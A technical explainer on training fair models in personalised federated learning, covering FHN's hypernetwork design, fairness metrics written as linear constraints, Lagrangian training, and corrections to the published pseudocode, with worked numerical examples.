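Hamman and Dutta also describe a calculation that a federation can run before training. Each client reports how many people it has in each combination of group and true label, and a convex optimisation finds the highest accuracy compatible with chosen limits on local and global disparity. The result is optimistic because the calculation lets predictions depend on the true labels, which a real model has to infer. The calculation can therefore rule out a set of limits, but it can't show that a trained model will meet them. Hamman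 and Dutta suggest extending the method to mixed requirements, such as demographic parity globally and equalized odds locally, but they worked out only the demographic parity version.

Whether global fairness matters depends on who is responsible for the combined outcome. A hospital network with one owner has good reason to care about it, but Northfield and Ribera hire in different countries, and it is hard to see who would benefit if they equalised selection rates across both.

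### Why averaging fair models can produce an unfair one

Even if a suitable shared model exists, federated averaging may not find it. If every client trains a fair model on its own data and the server averages the weights, the resulting model may not be fair, because averaging two models' weights does not average their decisions.

Two hypothetical banks approve anyone who scores at least 1 point. One bank's model gives 1 point for a steady job and nothing for owning a home, and the other's does the reverse. Half of the men have both a job and a home, and half have neither. Half of the women have only a job, and the other half have only a home. Each model approves 50% of men and 50% of women. The averaged model gives half a point for each feature, so it approves only people with both, which means 50% of men and no women.

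Even a simple threshold was enough to cause this, and neural networks are much less linear. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *LoGoFair* that a client's debiasing may not survive averaging, especially in nonlinear models. In ordinary federated averaging, clients can correct the averaged model for fairness in the next round, but no client corrects the final average.

Averaging can also spread bias from one client to another. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, found that a few biased clients can pass their bias to all the others through a small number of the model's parameters. The resulting bias was higher than in a model trained on all the clients' data together, so they attribute it to the federated algorithm as well as the data.

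But averaging sometimes helps. Bendoukha, Arcolezi and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, studied how opposite biases can cancel out when the server combines updates. In the simplest case, one bank's model adds a point for being male, another's subtracts a point, and the averaged model gives sex no weight. This removes the bias from the model itself, whereas opposite gaps that cancel only in the federation's statistics leave applicants at each bank as badly off as before.

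Bendoukha and colleagues use this effect in two ways. One method adjusts each client's weight in the average according to how fair its update is, and the other selects the clients in each round whose biases best offset one another. They report up to 60% less discrimination than with standard federated averaging, with similar predictive performance.

These findings are compatible with Chang and Shokri's, because biases cancel only when they point in opposite directions. If most of the biased clients disadvantage women, little offsets their bias, so a federation shouldn't count on cancellation. The selection method also works towards one given metric, so it does not settle which metric to use when Northfield wants demographic parity and Ribera wants equalized odds. A client that gets little weight because its bias doesn't offset the others' may also end up with a model that suits its applicants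 poorly.

### When a shared model is enough

A federation can decide in this order:

1. **Check each client's own requirements.** If a client needs both metrics for the same attribute, multiply the difference in its base rates by the TPR − FPR that it wants from the model. If the result exceeds the sum of its tolerances, the client must change its requirements, because no federated design can meet them.
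2. **Look for conflicts between clients.** If one client needs demographic parity and another needs equalized odds, do the same calculation with the base rates of the client that needs parity. If the result is well above the two tolerances combined, go straight to separate models.
3. **Compare the clients' populations.** If they use the same metric and attribute, and have similar base rates and proportions of each group, start with a shared model. If the majority group differs between clients, expect a shared model to cost some of them accuracy.
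4. **Test a shared model if the question is still open.** Train one and measure it on each client's own held-out data. Keep it only if every client meets its tolerance and none loses much accuracy compared with a fair model of its own.
5. **Check any global requirement separately.** Add up the clients' counts for each group, whether they share a model or not.

Northfield's base rates may be enough to determine, at the second step, whether one model could satisfy both Northfield and Ribera. Adding Calder makes the question harder because Calder wants demographic parity by age. A model for all three would have to be fair by age at Calder and by sex at the other two. The base-rate calculation can't rule that out, since it compares two metrics for the same groups. But each client would lose accuracy to constraints it didn't ask for, and only a trial can show how much.

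## Writing a fairness metric as linear constraints

Northfield's requirement sheet specifies a metric, an attribute and a tolerance, but a training algorithm needs inequalities it can evaluate from a model's predictions. FHN takes these inequalities from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), which writes many fairness metrics in one standard form. Clients with different metrics can then run the same training code with different numbers.

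### Averages, a matrix and a tolerance

The standard form is:

Mµ(h) ≤ c

Here h is the classifier and µ(h) is a list of averages of its predictions. Each average is defined as:

µⱼ(h) = E[ gⱼ(X, A, Y, h(X)) | Eⱼ ]

X is a person's record, A is the sensitive attribute and Y is the true label. The event Eⱼ defines the group to average over, such as all women, and gⱼ is the quantity to average. For demographic parity and equalized odds, gⱼ is the decision h(X), which is 1 for a selected applicant and 0 for a rejected one, so every average is a selection rate. Each row of the matrix M combines the averages into one requirement, and the matching entry of c is its tolerance.

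Demographic parity with two groups uses three averages: the selection rates for women, for men and for everyone. Each group's rate should equal the overall rate. To allow a tolerance, Agarwal and colleagues split each equation into two inequalities, one limiting how far the group's rate can be above the overall rate and one limiting how far it can be below. Two groups need four inequalities, each of which is a row in the constraint matrix.

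Suppose a client's model selects 30% of women, who make up 40% of applicants, and 50% of men. The overall rate is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.42. With c = 0.05 in every row, the constraints are:

| Requirement | Women | Men | Everyone | Mµ | Excess over c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women not too far above overall rate | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.12 | None |
| Women not too far below | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
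| Men not too far above | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Men not too far below | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.08 | None |

The three middle columns are M. Two rows fail, because women are 0.12 below the overall rate and men are 0.08 above it.

### The gap between groups can be larger than c

The tolerance c limits each group's distance from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be as large as 2c. The *Reductions* user guide for Fairlearn, an open-source fairness library, warns about this.

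The group sizes determine how close the gap can get to 2c. With two groups, each group's distance from the overall rate is the gap times the other group's share of applicants. For the client above, women's distance is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. All four rows are satisfied when the larger group's share times the gap is at most c, so this client could have a gap of up to 0.05 / 0.6 = 0.083. The limit would be 0.10 with equal groups and 0.056 if one group made up 90% of applicants.

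A client whose tolerance refers to the gap between groups can set c to half that tolerance, which always keeps the gap within it. With two groups, the client can instead leave out the overall rate and write two rows that compare women with men directly. Comparing each group with the overall rate takes fewer rows when there are many groups. Five groups need 10 rows, compared with 20 if every pair has a row in each direction.

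This form can also express ratios. Northfield wants men's selection rate to be at least 80% of women's, which is the row 0.8 × µ(women) − µ(men) ≤ 0. For its current model, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.03, so the model violates the constraint. Unlike a fixed gap of 0.06, this row still enforces the 80% rule if women's selection rate changes. A second row with the sexes swapped would stop the model from overcorrecting. Fairlearn also has a ratio setting, but it compares each group with the overall rate, so a setting of 0.8 could allow a ratio between the groups as low as 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

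### Six averages and eight rows for equalized odds

Equalized odds needs separate selection rates for qualified and unqualified applicants. There are three true positive rates (women, men and everyone) and three false positive rates, and each set of three needs its own four rows. Ribera's model has true positive rates of 0.69 for women and 0.78 for men, and false positive rates of 0.08 and 0.12. If men and women are equally numerous among both qualified and unqualified applicants, the overall rates are 0.735 and 0.10:

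| Requirement | Women, qualified | Men, qualified | All, qualified | Women, unqualified | Men, unqualified | All, unqualified | Mµ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women's TPR not too high | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.045 |
| Women's TPR not too low | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Men's TPR not too high | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Men's TPR not too low | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.045 |
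| Women's FPR not too high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.02 |
| Women's FPR not too low | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Men's FPR not too high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.02 |
| Men's FPR not too low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.02 |

Ribera allows an equalized-odds gap of 0.05. If it set c to 0.05, every row would pass even though its true positive rates differ by 0.09. With c = 0.025, two of the true-positive rows correctly fail, each by 0.02.

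A client that wants several metrics can stack their rows in one matrix. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become vacuous if the metrics contradict each other, as demographic parity and equalized odds do when base rates differ. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the method to several metrics at once and to decisions with more than two outcomes. For example, if an employer sorts applicants into interview, waiting list and rejection, each group has an average for each outcome.

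### Why predictive parity and calibration do not fit

The event Eⱼ must not depend on the classifier. "All qualified women" meets this condition because the average covers the same people whatever the model decides. Predictive parity doesn't meet it, because it requires that the same share of the people a model selects be qualified in each group, and changing the model changes who is selected. Calibration doesn't meet it either, because it averages over the people who get a particular score from the model.

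As a result, these metrics do not average as simply as selection rates do. Suppose one model approves 10 loans, of which 9 are repaid, and another approves 90, of which 45 are repaid. If a bank tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which model to use, it can expect 50 approvals, midway between 10 and 90, and 27 repayments. The share repaid is 54%, well below 70%, the midpoint of the two models' rates of 90% and 50%.

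Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, get around this by fixing the value that every group must reach. If 85% of approved applicants must repay in each group, the requirement becomes "repaid approvals minus 0.85 times all approvals equals zero", which is linear. Fixing the value also rules out models in which all groups share some other value, so Buyl and colleagues let the target change during training. They have no formal proof that this converges, but it works in their experiments, although these metrics were far harder to enforce than the linear ones.

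The two papers disagree about treatment equality, which compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group. Agarwal and colleagues list it among the metrics that can be written as linear constraints, while Buyl and colleagues group it with predictive parity, which can't. Buyl and colleagues are right if the metric is the ratio itself, because its denominator, the number of false positives, depends on the classifier.

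### Turning the constraints into a min-max problem

The client wants the most accurate classifier that satisfies its constraints:

minimise err(h) subject to Mµ(h) ≤ c

Agarwal and colleagues give each row a multiplier, λₖ ≥ 0, and add the weighted rows to the error:

L(h, λ) = err(h) + λᵀ(Mµ(h) − c)

For the client with selection rates of 0.30 and 0.50, the two failing rows add 0.07λ₂ + 0.03λ₃. The two passing rows subtract 0.17λ₁ + 0.13λ₄. Now imagine an opponent who chooses the multipliers to make L as large as possible. The opponent would set λ₁ and λ₄ to zero and raise the other two without limit. Against a classifier that satisfied every row, the opponent could do no better than make the whole penalty zero, which would leave only the error. The original problem is therefore equivalent to:

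min over h of [ max over λ ≥ 0 of L(h, λ) ]

An algorithm can't use infinite multipliers, so Agarwal and colleagues require them to add up to at most B. The opponent's best choice is then to put all of B on the row with the largest excess, which makes the objective for the client's model err(h) + 0.07B. Suppose the client's model has an error of 0.20 and the best fair model has an error of 0.25. The unfair model's objective is 0.235 with B = 0.5, which is lower than the fair model's 0.25, but it rises to 0.90 with B = 10. Since two error rates can't differ by more than 1, the best solution can't exceed c by more than 1/B in any row.

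### A game that returns a random mix of classifiers

Agarwal and colleagues solve this problem as a game between two players, one choosing the classifier and the other choosing the multipliers. In each round:

1. The second player shifts weight towards the rows that have failed most so far, using a rule called exponentiated gradient.
2. The first player converts the multipliers into a cost for each possible decision, and trains a new classifier to minimise the total cost.
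3. The algorithm averages all the choices so far. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount, ν, by switching.

For example, suppose the row about women's rate being too low has a multiplier of 0.2 and the others have multipliers of zero. If women are 40% of applicants, the penalty for selecting a woman falls by 0.3 and the penalty for selecting a man rises by 0.2. The penalty for wrongly selecting someone is normally 1, so it becomes 0.7 for an unqualified woman and 1.2 for an unqualified man. Any learning method that accepts weighted examples can carry out this step. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four datasets, where their method generally matched or beat the alternatives they tested.

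The game returns Q, a mix of the classifiers from all rounds. To decide about an applicant, the client draws one classifier from Q at random and uses its prediction. Suppose women's selection rate is 0.12 below the overall rate under one classifier and 0.02 above it under a less accurate one. An equal mix of the two brings the rate to 0.05 below, which just meets the tolerance, and has an error rate midway between theirs.

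Error and selection rates are thus linear in the mixing proportions, however complicated the individual classifiers are. This is why the game has a solution where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and why the order of min and max doesn't matter.

The constraints are not linear in a neural network's weights. If they were, averaging the weights of two models that satisfied them would always give another model that did. In the previous section's example of two banks, averaging the weights of two fair models produced an unfair one. Tossing a coin to choose between the two original models would still approve half of each sex, because it averages their approval rates instead of their weights.

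Agarwal and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the mix's error is at most 2ν above that of the best fair mix, and that no row exceeds c by more than (1 + 2ν)/B. Raising B tightens the second limit, but the maximum number of rounds grows with the square of B. The proof assumes that the first player finds the best possible classifier in every round, which nobody can ensure for a neural network.

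A random mix of classifiers can also give two applicants with identical records different answers from the same client, which would be hard to defend to the one who is rejected. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also suggest trying a grid of multipliers and keeping the best single classifier. With two groups and demographic parity, the search covers only one number. With four groups, it covers three numbers for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they consider too many for a grid search.

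### FHN's simpler method and the guarantee it gives up

Carey and colleagues judged the game too expensive for federated learning because it trains so many classifiers. In FHN, a client trains one network with weights θ, and adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent while it adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, write out the updates for this kind of method, which in the notation used here are:

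λ ← max(0, λ + ηλ(Mµ(θ) − c))

θ ← θ − ηθ∇[ loss(θ) + λᵀ(Mµ(θ) − c) ]

The two η values are step sizes, and FHN also limits the sum of the multipliers to B. Suppose the client in the worked example starts with all multipliers at zero and uses ηλ = 1. After one update, the multipliers for the two failing rows are 0.07 and 0.03, and the others are still zero. If nothing improves, the two nonzero multipliers double at the next update, so the gradient puts more weight on reducing the gap. Once the gap between women's rate and the overall rate shrinks to 0.03, the women's multiplier falls by 0.02 at each update, and training can put more weight on accuracy.

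Some of Carey and colleagues' formulas for FHN need correcting before use. They give the penalty as λᵀMµ − c, so λ does not multiply c. Gradient ascent on that expression would raise a multiplier whenever its row of Mµ was above zero, even within the tolerance, so c would have no effect on training. This is probably a slip, because they place c correctly when they restate Agarwal and colleagues' formula. Their pseudocode also omits the update of λ.

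An adaptive multiplier has a clear advantage over a fixed penalty because the client can specify the limit it wants instead of guessing a weight that might produce it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. The adaptive method came within a percentage point of the target for a wide range of step sizes, but none of the fixed weights they tried came that close. In a different task, finding a suitable fixed weight took seven full training runs.

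FHN gives up the proof that training ends near a fair and accurate solution. A toy problem from Ramirez and colleagues shows what can go wrong. A model has one weight, x, between 0 and π/2. Its error is cos x, and its unfairness is sin x, which must not exceed 0.5. The best single answer is x = π/6, with an error of 0.87. But for any multiplier λ below 1, the lowest value of cos x + λ sin x is at x = π/2, which is as unfair as possible, and for any multiplier above 1 it is at x = 0, which has the highest error, so no multiplier makes π/6 the best choice. A half-and-half mix of the two extremes, however, has an average unfairness of 0.5 and an average error of only 0.5.

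*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) makes the same point with a two-dimensional example. It proves that a mix of models needs at most one more model than there are constraints, so up to five networks for the demographic-parity matrix and nine for equalized odds. FHN returns a single network for each client, so it can't rely on this result.

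A single network trained this way may still do well, but its multipliers can overshoot, so the network repeatedly meets the constraint and then breaks it. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, analyse a remedy that needs little extra computation. It adds a term to the λ update that depends on how fast the excess is changing. If the excess falls from 0.07 to 0.04, the multiplier can start to fall before the row's constraint is met. They prove that, with suitable settings, this method can converge to every well-behaved local solution, including some that the plain updates can't reach. With enough of this damping, the adaptive method also finds π/6 in the toy problem.

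That proof requires smooth functions, and training from random batches of data adds another difficulty. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed the available algorithms and found none with guarantees for the general problem of training deep networks under constraints. FHN's lack of a guarantee is therefore normal for the field, but it makes c a target for training, so a client has to measure what its model achieves.

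Even if the guarantee had applied to FHN, its settings would have made the bound loose. Carey and colleagues set B to 1/eps, where eps is the violation they allow, and set c equal to eps. In one experiment, which predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, eps was 0.1 for demographic parity. The bound from Agarwal and colleagues would then allow each sex's rate to differ from the overall rate by slightly more than 0.2, and the gap between two groups of equal size to exceed 0.4.

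### Training on probabilities instead of decisions

Gradient descent cannot directly reduce the gap, because a classifier usually selects everyone whose score is above a threshold such as 0.5. A tiny change in the weights moves every score slightly but normally changes no decisions, so the selection rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. When a score does cross the threshold, the rate jumps and the gradient is undefined.

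The usual solution is to treat the score as a probability of selection and constrain its average. If three women have scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their selection rate in training is 0.4, although the model would select only one of the three. This average changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a useful gradient.

But equal average scores do not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose every woman has a score of 0.45, while half of the men have 0.85 and the other half have 0.05. The average is 0.45 for both sexes, so the training constraint is satisfied, yet with a threshold of 0.5 the model selects half of the men and no women.

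The weakness remains even when a method enforces the training constraint exactly. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) add a final layer to a network that moves each batch of scores to the nearest set satisfying the linear constraints. In this example, the layer would change nothing because the averages are already equal. Troxell and colleagues present such constraints as stand-ins for fairness in yes-or-no decisions, and as a closer match when the score itself is what matters.

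Cotter and colleagues suggest using both kinds of average. The weight update uses probabilities because it needs a gradient, but the multiplier update can count actual decisions because it needs only the size of the excess. In the example, the multipliers would keep rising despite the equal average scores, pushing women's scores up and men's down until the decisions changed. Cotter and colleagues' proof again applies to a random mix of models. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) describes a version that produces a single classifier, without guarantees. FHN could use both averages by changing only how it updates λ.

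## Training a hypernetwork that gives each client its own fair model

A client can now train a network under its own fairness constraints, but a client that trains alone learns nothing from the others. FHN connects the clients through a hypernetwork on the server, which generates each client's starting weights and improves as clients send back their changes to those weights. Carey and colleagues took this design from pFedHN, the method in *Personalized Federated Learning using Hypernetworks*, and added the fairness constraints.

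### How pFedHN works

The server in pFedHN holds a hypernetwork h with parameters φ. For each client i, it also holds a client embedding vᵢ, which is a short vector of numbers. It feeds the embedding to the hypernetwork to get the client's weights:

θᵢ = h(vᵢ; φ)

All clients share φ, and only the embedding differs between clients. The server learns both during training, so nobody has to describe the clients in advance.

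In each round, the server sends one client its weights θᵢ, and the client trains them on its own data and returns the change. By the chain rule, the effect of φ on the client's loss is the effect of φ on θᵢ times the effect of θᵢ on the loss. The server can calculate the first factor by itself, and the change the client returns gives the direction in which θᵢ should move.

The hypernetwork stays on the server, so its size doesn't affect the size of the messages. Suppose a client's network has 10,000 weights and the hypernetwork's last hidden layer has 100 units. The hypernetwork's output layer alone has about a million parameters, but each message between server and client contains only 10,000 numbers.

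The chain rule requires only one gradient from the client, but Shamsian and colleagues found that taking many local steps per round sped up training and improved accuracy. They tried 25 to 200 steps and chose 50. When they divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, each with images from only two of the ten classes, pFedHN reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for local-only training and 44.1% for FedAvg.

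The embeddings also came to reflect how similar the clients were. In another test, each of 100 clients had photographs from one of 20 broad categories, with five clients per category. Clients from the same category ended up with similar embeddings, although the server never received any photographs.

In one variant, each client keeps its own final layer and the hypernetwork generates the rest. In a test with 50 clients that each had to recognise a different alphabet, this raised accuracy from 72.0% to 81.9%. FHN generates the whole network instead. A private final layer might suit clients with different fairness metrics, because each could adjust its decisions without changing φ, but Carey and colleagues did not test this.

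### The linear case

Shamsian and colleagues also analyse a simple version in which both networks are linear. The client's weights are θᵢ = Wvᵢ, where W is a matrix with k columns and vᵢ contains k numbers. They assume that each client's features are uncorrelated and have the same scale. In a linear regression, the client's squared error is then a constant plus the squared distance between its weights and θ̄ᵢ, the weights it would have chosen by training alone. The hypernetwork's task becomes:

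minimise Σᵢ ‖Wvᵢ − θ̄ᵢ‖²

The solution is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the k directions that best reproduce a set of points. W contains the directions, and vᵢ contains the client's position along each of them.

k determines how much the clients share. With k = 1, all clients get the same model apart from its scale. With k at least the number of clients, each client gets back exactly the model it would have trained alone, so joining brings no benefit. Between these extremes, PCA filters out noise. The model that a client with few records trains alone is partly random error, and much of that error lies outside the directions the clients share.

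The same filter could remove the effect of a fairness constraint. Suppose nine clients training alone would each learn the weights (2, 0), and a tenth would learn (2, 1) because its unusual constraint requires some weight on the second feature. With k = 1, the tenth client gets about (2.05, 0.10), so the filter removes about nine-tenths of the adjustment. With k = 2, all ten clients keep their own weights.

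FHN's hypernetwork is not linear, so it may not have this problem. Still, a client that is alone in using its fairness metric has more reason than the others to check the model it receives. Longer embeddings reduce the risk. For n clients, Shamsian and colleagues set the embedding length to 1 + n/4, rounded down, which gives 2 numbers for four clients and 26 for 100. Carey and colleagues do not list an embedding length among their settings.

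### Hypernetwork methods in 2025 and 2026

The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) lists server-side hypernetworks among the usual ways to personalise a federated model, but researchers have also found weaknesses in the original design.

pFedHN can do worse than local-only training in larger federations. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested it in *Hypernetworks for Model-Heterogeneous Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with ten classes per client. With 100 clients, pFedHN reached 58.9% accuracy and local-only training 40.4%. With 200 clients, pFedHN fell to 32.8%, below the 34.7% of local-only training. Their own hypernetwork reached 60.1%. It generates a client's weights in blocks, with a separate embedding for each block, and clients whose networks have similar numbers of weights share an output layer. This method also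 lets clients use networks of different designs, and a client has to disclose only how many weights its network has.

Other methods replace the learned embedding with a description that the client calculates from its data. In *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning* (2026), each client builds its description by combining numerical representations of its records. In *Amortizing Federated Adaptation*, Gupta, Shanker and Sethi (2026) use class frequencies and summary statistics of the features. Their hypernetwork generates starting values for LoRA, a small set of trainable weights that adapts a large pretrained model while the model's own weights stay fixed. They report that clients needed a fifth of the usual local training to match earlier federated LoRA methods.

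If FHN described clients only by their data, Northfield and Ribera would get similar models whenever their applicants were similar, even though one wants demographic parity and the other equalized odds. To prevent this, the description would also have to include each client's metric and tolerance. A learned embedding avoids the problem because the two clients' updates move their embeddings in different directions.

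Each client can also have its own hypernetwork, instead of relying on one at the server. *Hypernetwork Aggregation for Decentralized Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) gives every client a small hypernetwork, and clients exchange its parameters directly with their neighbours. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2026) also puts a hypernetwork at each client, to make it harder for a server to reconstruct training records from updates. The client shares only the hypernetwork's parameters and keeps its embedding and final layer private. Both designs require clients to send the hypernetwork's parameters, so it must be small to limit communication.

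Developers have also started to use hypernetworks to personalise language models on phones and other devices. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) warns that these methods serve unusual users badly because they rely on what they learned from other people. An organisation with an unusual fairness constraint could have the same problem in FHN.

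### One round of FHN

In FHN, each client has its own constraint matrix Mᵢ, tolerances cᵢ and multipliers λᵢ. The federation looks for the φ and embeddings that solve:

min over φ, v₁ … vₙ of [ max over λ₁ … λₙ ≥ 0 of (1/n) Σᵢ ( lossᵢ(θᵢ) + λᵢᵀ(Mᵢµᵢ(θᵢ) − cᵢ) ) ], where θᵢ = h(vᵢ; φ)

Each client's multipliers must add up to no more than its limit, Bᵢ. The sum over clients weights every client equally, whereas FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more records.

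A round has four steps, which appear here with corrections to the published algorithm:

1. **Generate.** The server picks a client at random, calculates θᵢ = h(vᵢ; φ) and sends these weights to the client.
2. **Train locally.** The client copies the weights as θᵢ′ and takes 50 steps. In each step, it draws a batch of records and updates λᵢ and θᵢ′ by the two rules in the previous section, with its own Mᵢ and cᵢ. If the multipliers add up to more than Bᵢ, the client scales them down.
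3. **Return the change.** The client sends Δθᵢ = θᵢ′ − θᵢ to the server and keeps λᵢ for its next turn.
4. **Update the hypernetwork.** The server moves φ and the client's embedding so that the hypernetwork's output for this client gets closer to θᵢ′:

   φ ← φ + α(∂θᵢ/∂φ)ᵀΔθᵢ

   vᵢ ← vᵢ + α(∂θᵢ/∂vᵢ)ᵀΔθᵢ

The server does the same calculation whichever fairness metric a client enforces, because it needs the client's weight changes but not the constraint that produced them.

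### Corrections to the published algorithm

Carey and colleagues' pseudocode would not work if implemented exactly as written. Besides the misplaced c described in the previous section, four things need correcting.

Carey and colleagues write λ, M and c without a client index, as if all clients had the same ones. But demographic parity for two groups needs four multipliers and equalized odds needs eight, so clients using these metrics need λs of different lengths. Clients with the same metric also need separate multipliers. Otherwise, a large gap at one bank would increase the penalty at another bank that had already met its tolerance. They also give the length of µ as the number of sensitive features, but demographic parity by sex has one sensitive feature and needs three averages in µ.

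As the previous section noted, the pseudocode never updates the multiplier λ. If λ starts at zero, the penalty stays at zero and every client trains for accuracy alone.

The client also has to keep its multipliers between turns, which Carey and colleagues do not mention. Suppose a row stays 0.07 above its tolerance and the multiplier's step size is 0.01. After one turn of 50 local steps, the multiplier is only 0.035. If the client reset it to zero every turn, it would never get much higher, but if the client kept it, it would reach 1.75 after 50 turns.

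Carey and colleagues define Δθᵢ as the new weights minus the old ones, but their server subtracts this update instead of adding it. For example, suppose a hypernetwork has a single parameter φ and outputs θ = φv. With φ = 1 and v = 2, the server sends the client θ = 2. Local training raises θ to 2.5, so Δθ = 0.5. The derivative of θ with respect to φ is v = 2, and the server's step size is 0.1.

- The printed rule gives φ = 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The client's next model is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is further from 2.5 than before.
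- The corrected rule gives φ = 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.1. The next model is 2.2, which is closer.

The plus sign appears because the server uses gradient descent to reduce the squared distance ½‖θᵢ′ − h(vᵢ; φ)‖². The gradient with respect to φ is −(∂θᵢ/∂φ)ᵀΔθᵢ, and subtracting it cancels the minus sign.

The pseudocode for pFedHN contains the same error, and Zhang and colleagues repeat it in theirs. Shamsian and colleagues derive their update from this squared distance, so only the pseudocode is wrong. The experiments probably used the right sign, because the printed rule would move the hypernetwork away from every improvement a client made. *Personalized Federated Learning using Hypernetworks* notes that in practice the updates use ordinary backpropagation instead of the printed matrix products. A developer who uses backpropagation should pass the old weights minus the new ones to the optimiser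 as the gradient, since the optimiser will subtract it.

The printed formula for updating the embeddings includes the derivative of φ with respect to the embeddings. But φ does not depend on the embeddings, so this derivative is zero, and the formula as printed would never change them. The formula should use the derivative of θᵢ with respect to vᵢ instead. In the one-parameter example, this derivative equals φ = 1, so v moves from 2 to 2 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 2.05. After both updates, the client's next model is 1.1 × 2.05 = 2.255.

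Carey and colleagues add that their code updates the whole table of embeddings in every round, while the pFedHN pseudocode updates only one client's embedding. This should make little difference, because the other clients' embeddings are not used to generate θᵢ. Their gradients are therefore zero, and they can change only through optimiser effects such as momentum or weight decay.

### Who learns which metric a client uses

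A client's matrix, tolerances, multipliers and sensitive attribute stay with the client. Each client receives only its own weights. Clients don't send the server their metrics, but the server may be able to infer them.

The server generates the client's model, so it can run that model on any suitable records. If it has job applications with the applicants' sex and true labels, it can compare selection rates and error rates between men and women. A model with nearly equal selection rates and clearly unequal error rates probably comes from a client that enforces demographic parity. The embeddings could also reveal the metric, since pFedHN's embeddings grouped similar clients together. Carey and colleagues do not report whether FHN's embeddings group clients by metric.

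A client should therefore assume that the server could discover its metric. This matters little if the federation already makes clients write down their metrics and reasons. The bigger concern is that the server cannot confirm what a client enforces during training. A client that declared demographic parity but set all its multipliers to zero would send back weight changes in the same form as an honest client.

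### The settings Carey and colleagues used

Carey and colleagues tested FHN on two standard datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Adult contains US census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The sensitive attribute in both is gender, which the researchers treat as binary.

The hypernetwork had five hidden layers of 100 units each. Training ran for 5,000 rounds, with one client per round and 50 local steps. The other settings depended on the dataset:

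| Setting | COMPAS | Adult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size | 64 | 256 |
| Client learning rate, η | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Hypernetwork learning rate, α | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Tolerance c for demographic parity | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Tolerance c for equalized odds | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Limit B for demographic parity | 10 | 100 |
| Limit B for equalized odds | 100 | 100 |

The 50 local steps are probably batches, although the paper in one place calls them "epochs", which would mean 50 full passes over the client's data. With demographic parity on Adult, 5,000 rounds took 18 minutes, or about 0.2 seconds per round, which is plausible for 50 batches but not for 50 passes over thousands of records.

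The list doesn't include ηλ, the step size for the multipliers, so anyone reproducing FHN has to choose it themselves. The choice matters because it determines how quickly a client reacts to an unfair model.

Carey and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rates and weight decay that gave the best average accuracy across clients. This favours settings under which the fairness constraints have little effect, because those often give higher accuracy. A better rule would be to discard any setting under which a client misses its tolerance on validation data, then pick the most accurate of the rest.

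The number of rounds also needs to grow with the number of clients. With four clients, 5,000 rounds give each about 1,250 turns, or 62,500 local steps. With 100 clients, the same number of rounds gives each about 50 turns, or 2,500 steps. Carey and colleagues kept the number of rounds fixed when they added clients, so total training time stayed at about 22 minutes, but each client trained much less.

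### Adding a client after training

A new client can join without retraining the hypernetwork. In the procedure from pFedHN, the server freezes φ and learns only an embedding for the newcomer:

1. The server creates a new embedding, generates a model from it and sends the model to the client.
2. The client starts its multipliers at zero, trains the model under its own constraints and returns the change.
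3. The server uses the change to update the new embedding, but leaves φ as it is.
4. They repeat this until the client's accuracy and fairness gap on held-out data stop improving.

Freezing φ leaves the existing clients' models unchanged, so those clients do not have to check them again. It also reduces overfitting, because the server fits only a few numbers. With 100 clients, it would fit 26 under Shamsian and colleagues' rule, instead of thousands of weights.

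However, the newcomer can get only a model that the frozen hypernetwork can produce. In the linear example with k = 1, a client that needed (2, 1) could get no closer than about (2.05, 0.10), whatever its embedding. If Calder, which wants demographic parity by age, joined a federation whose clients had all trained for fairness by sex, the hypernetwork might be unable to produce a suitable model for it.

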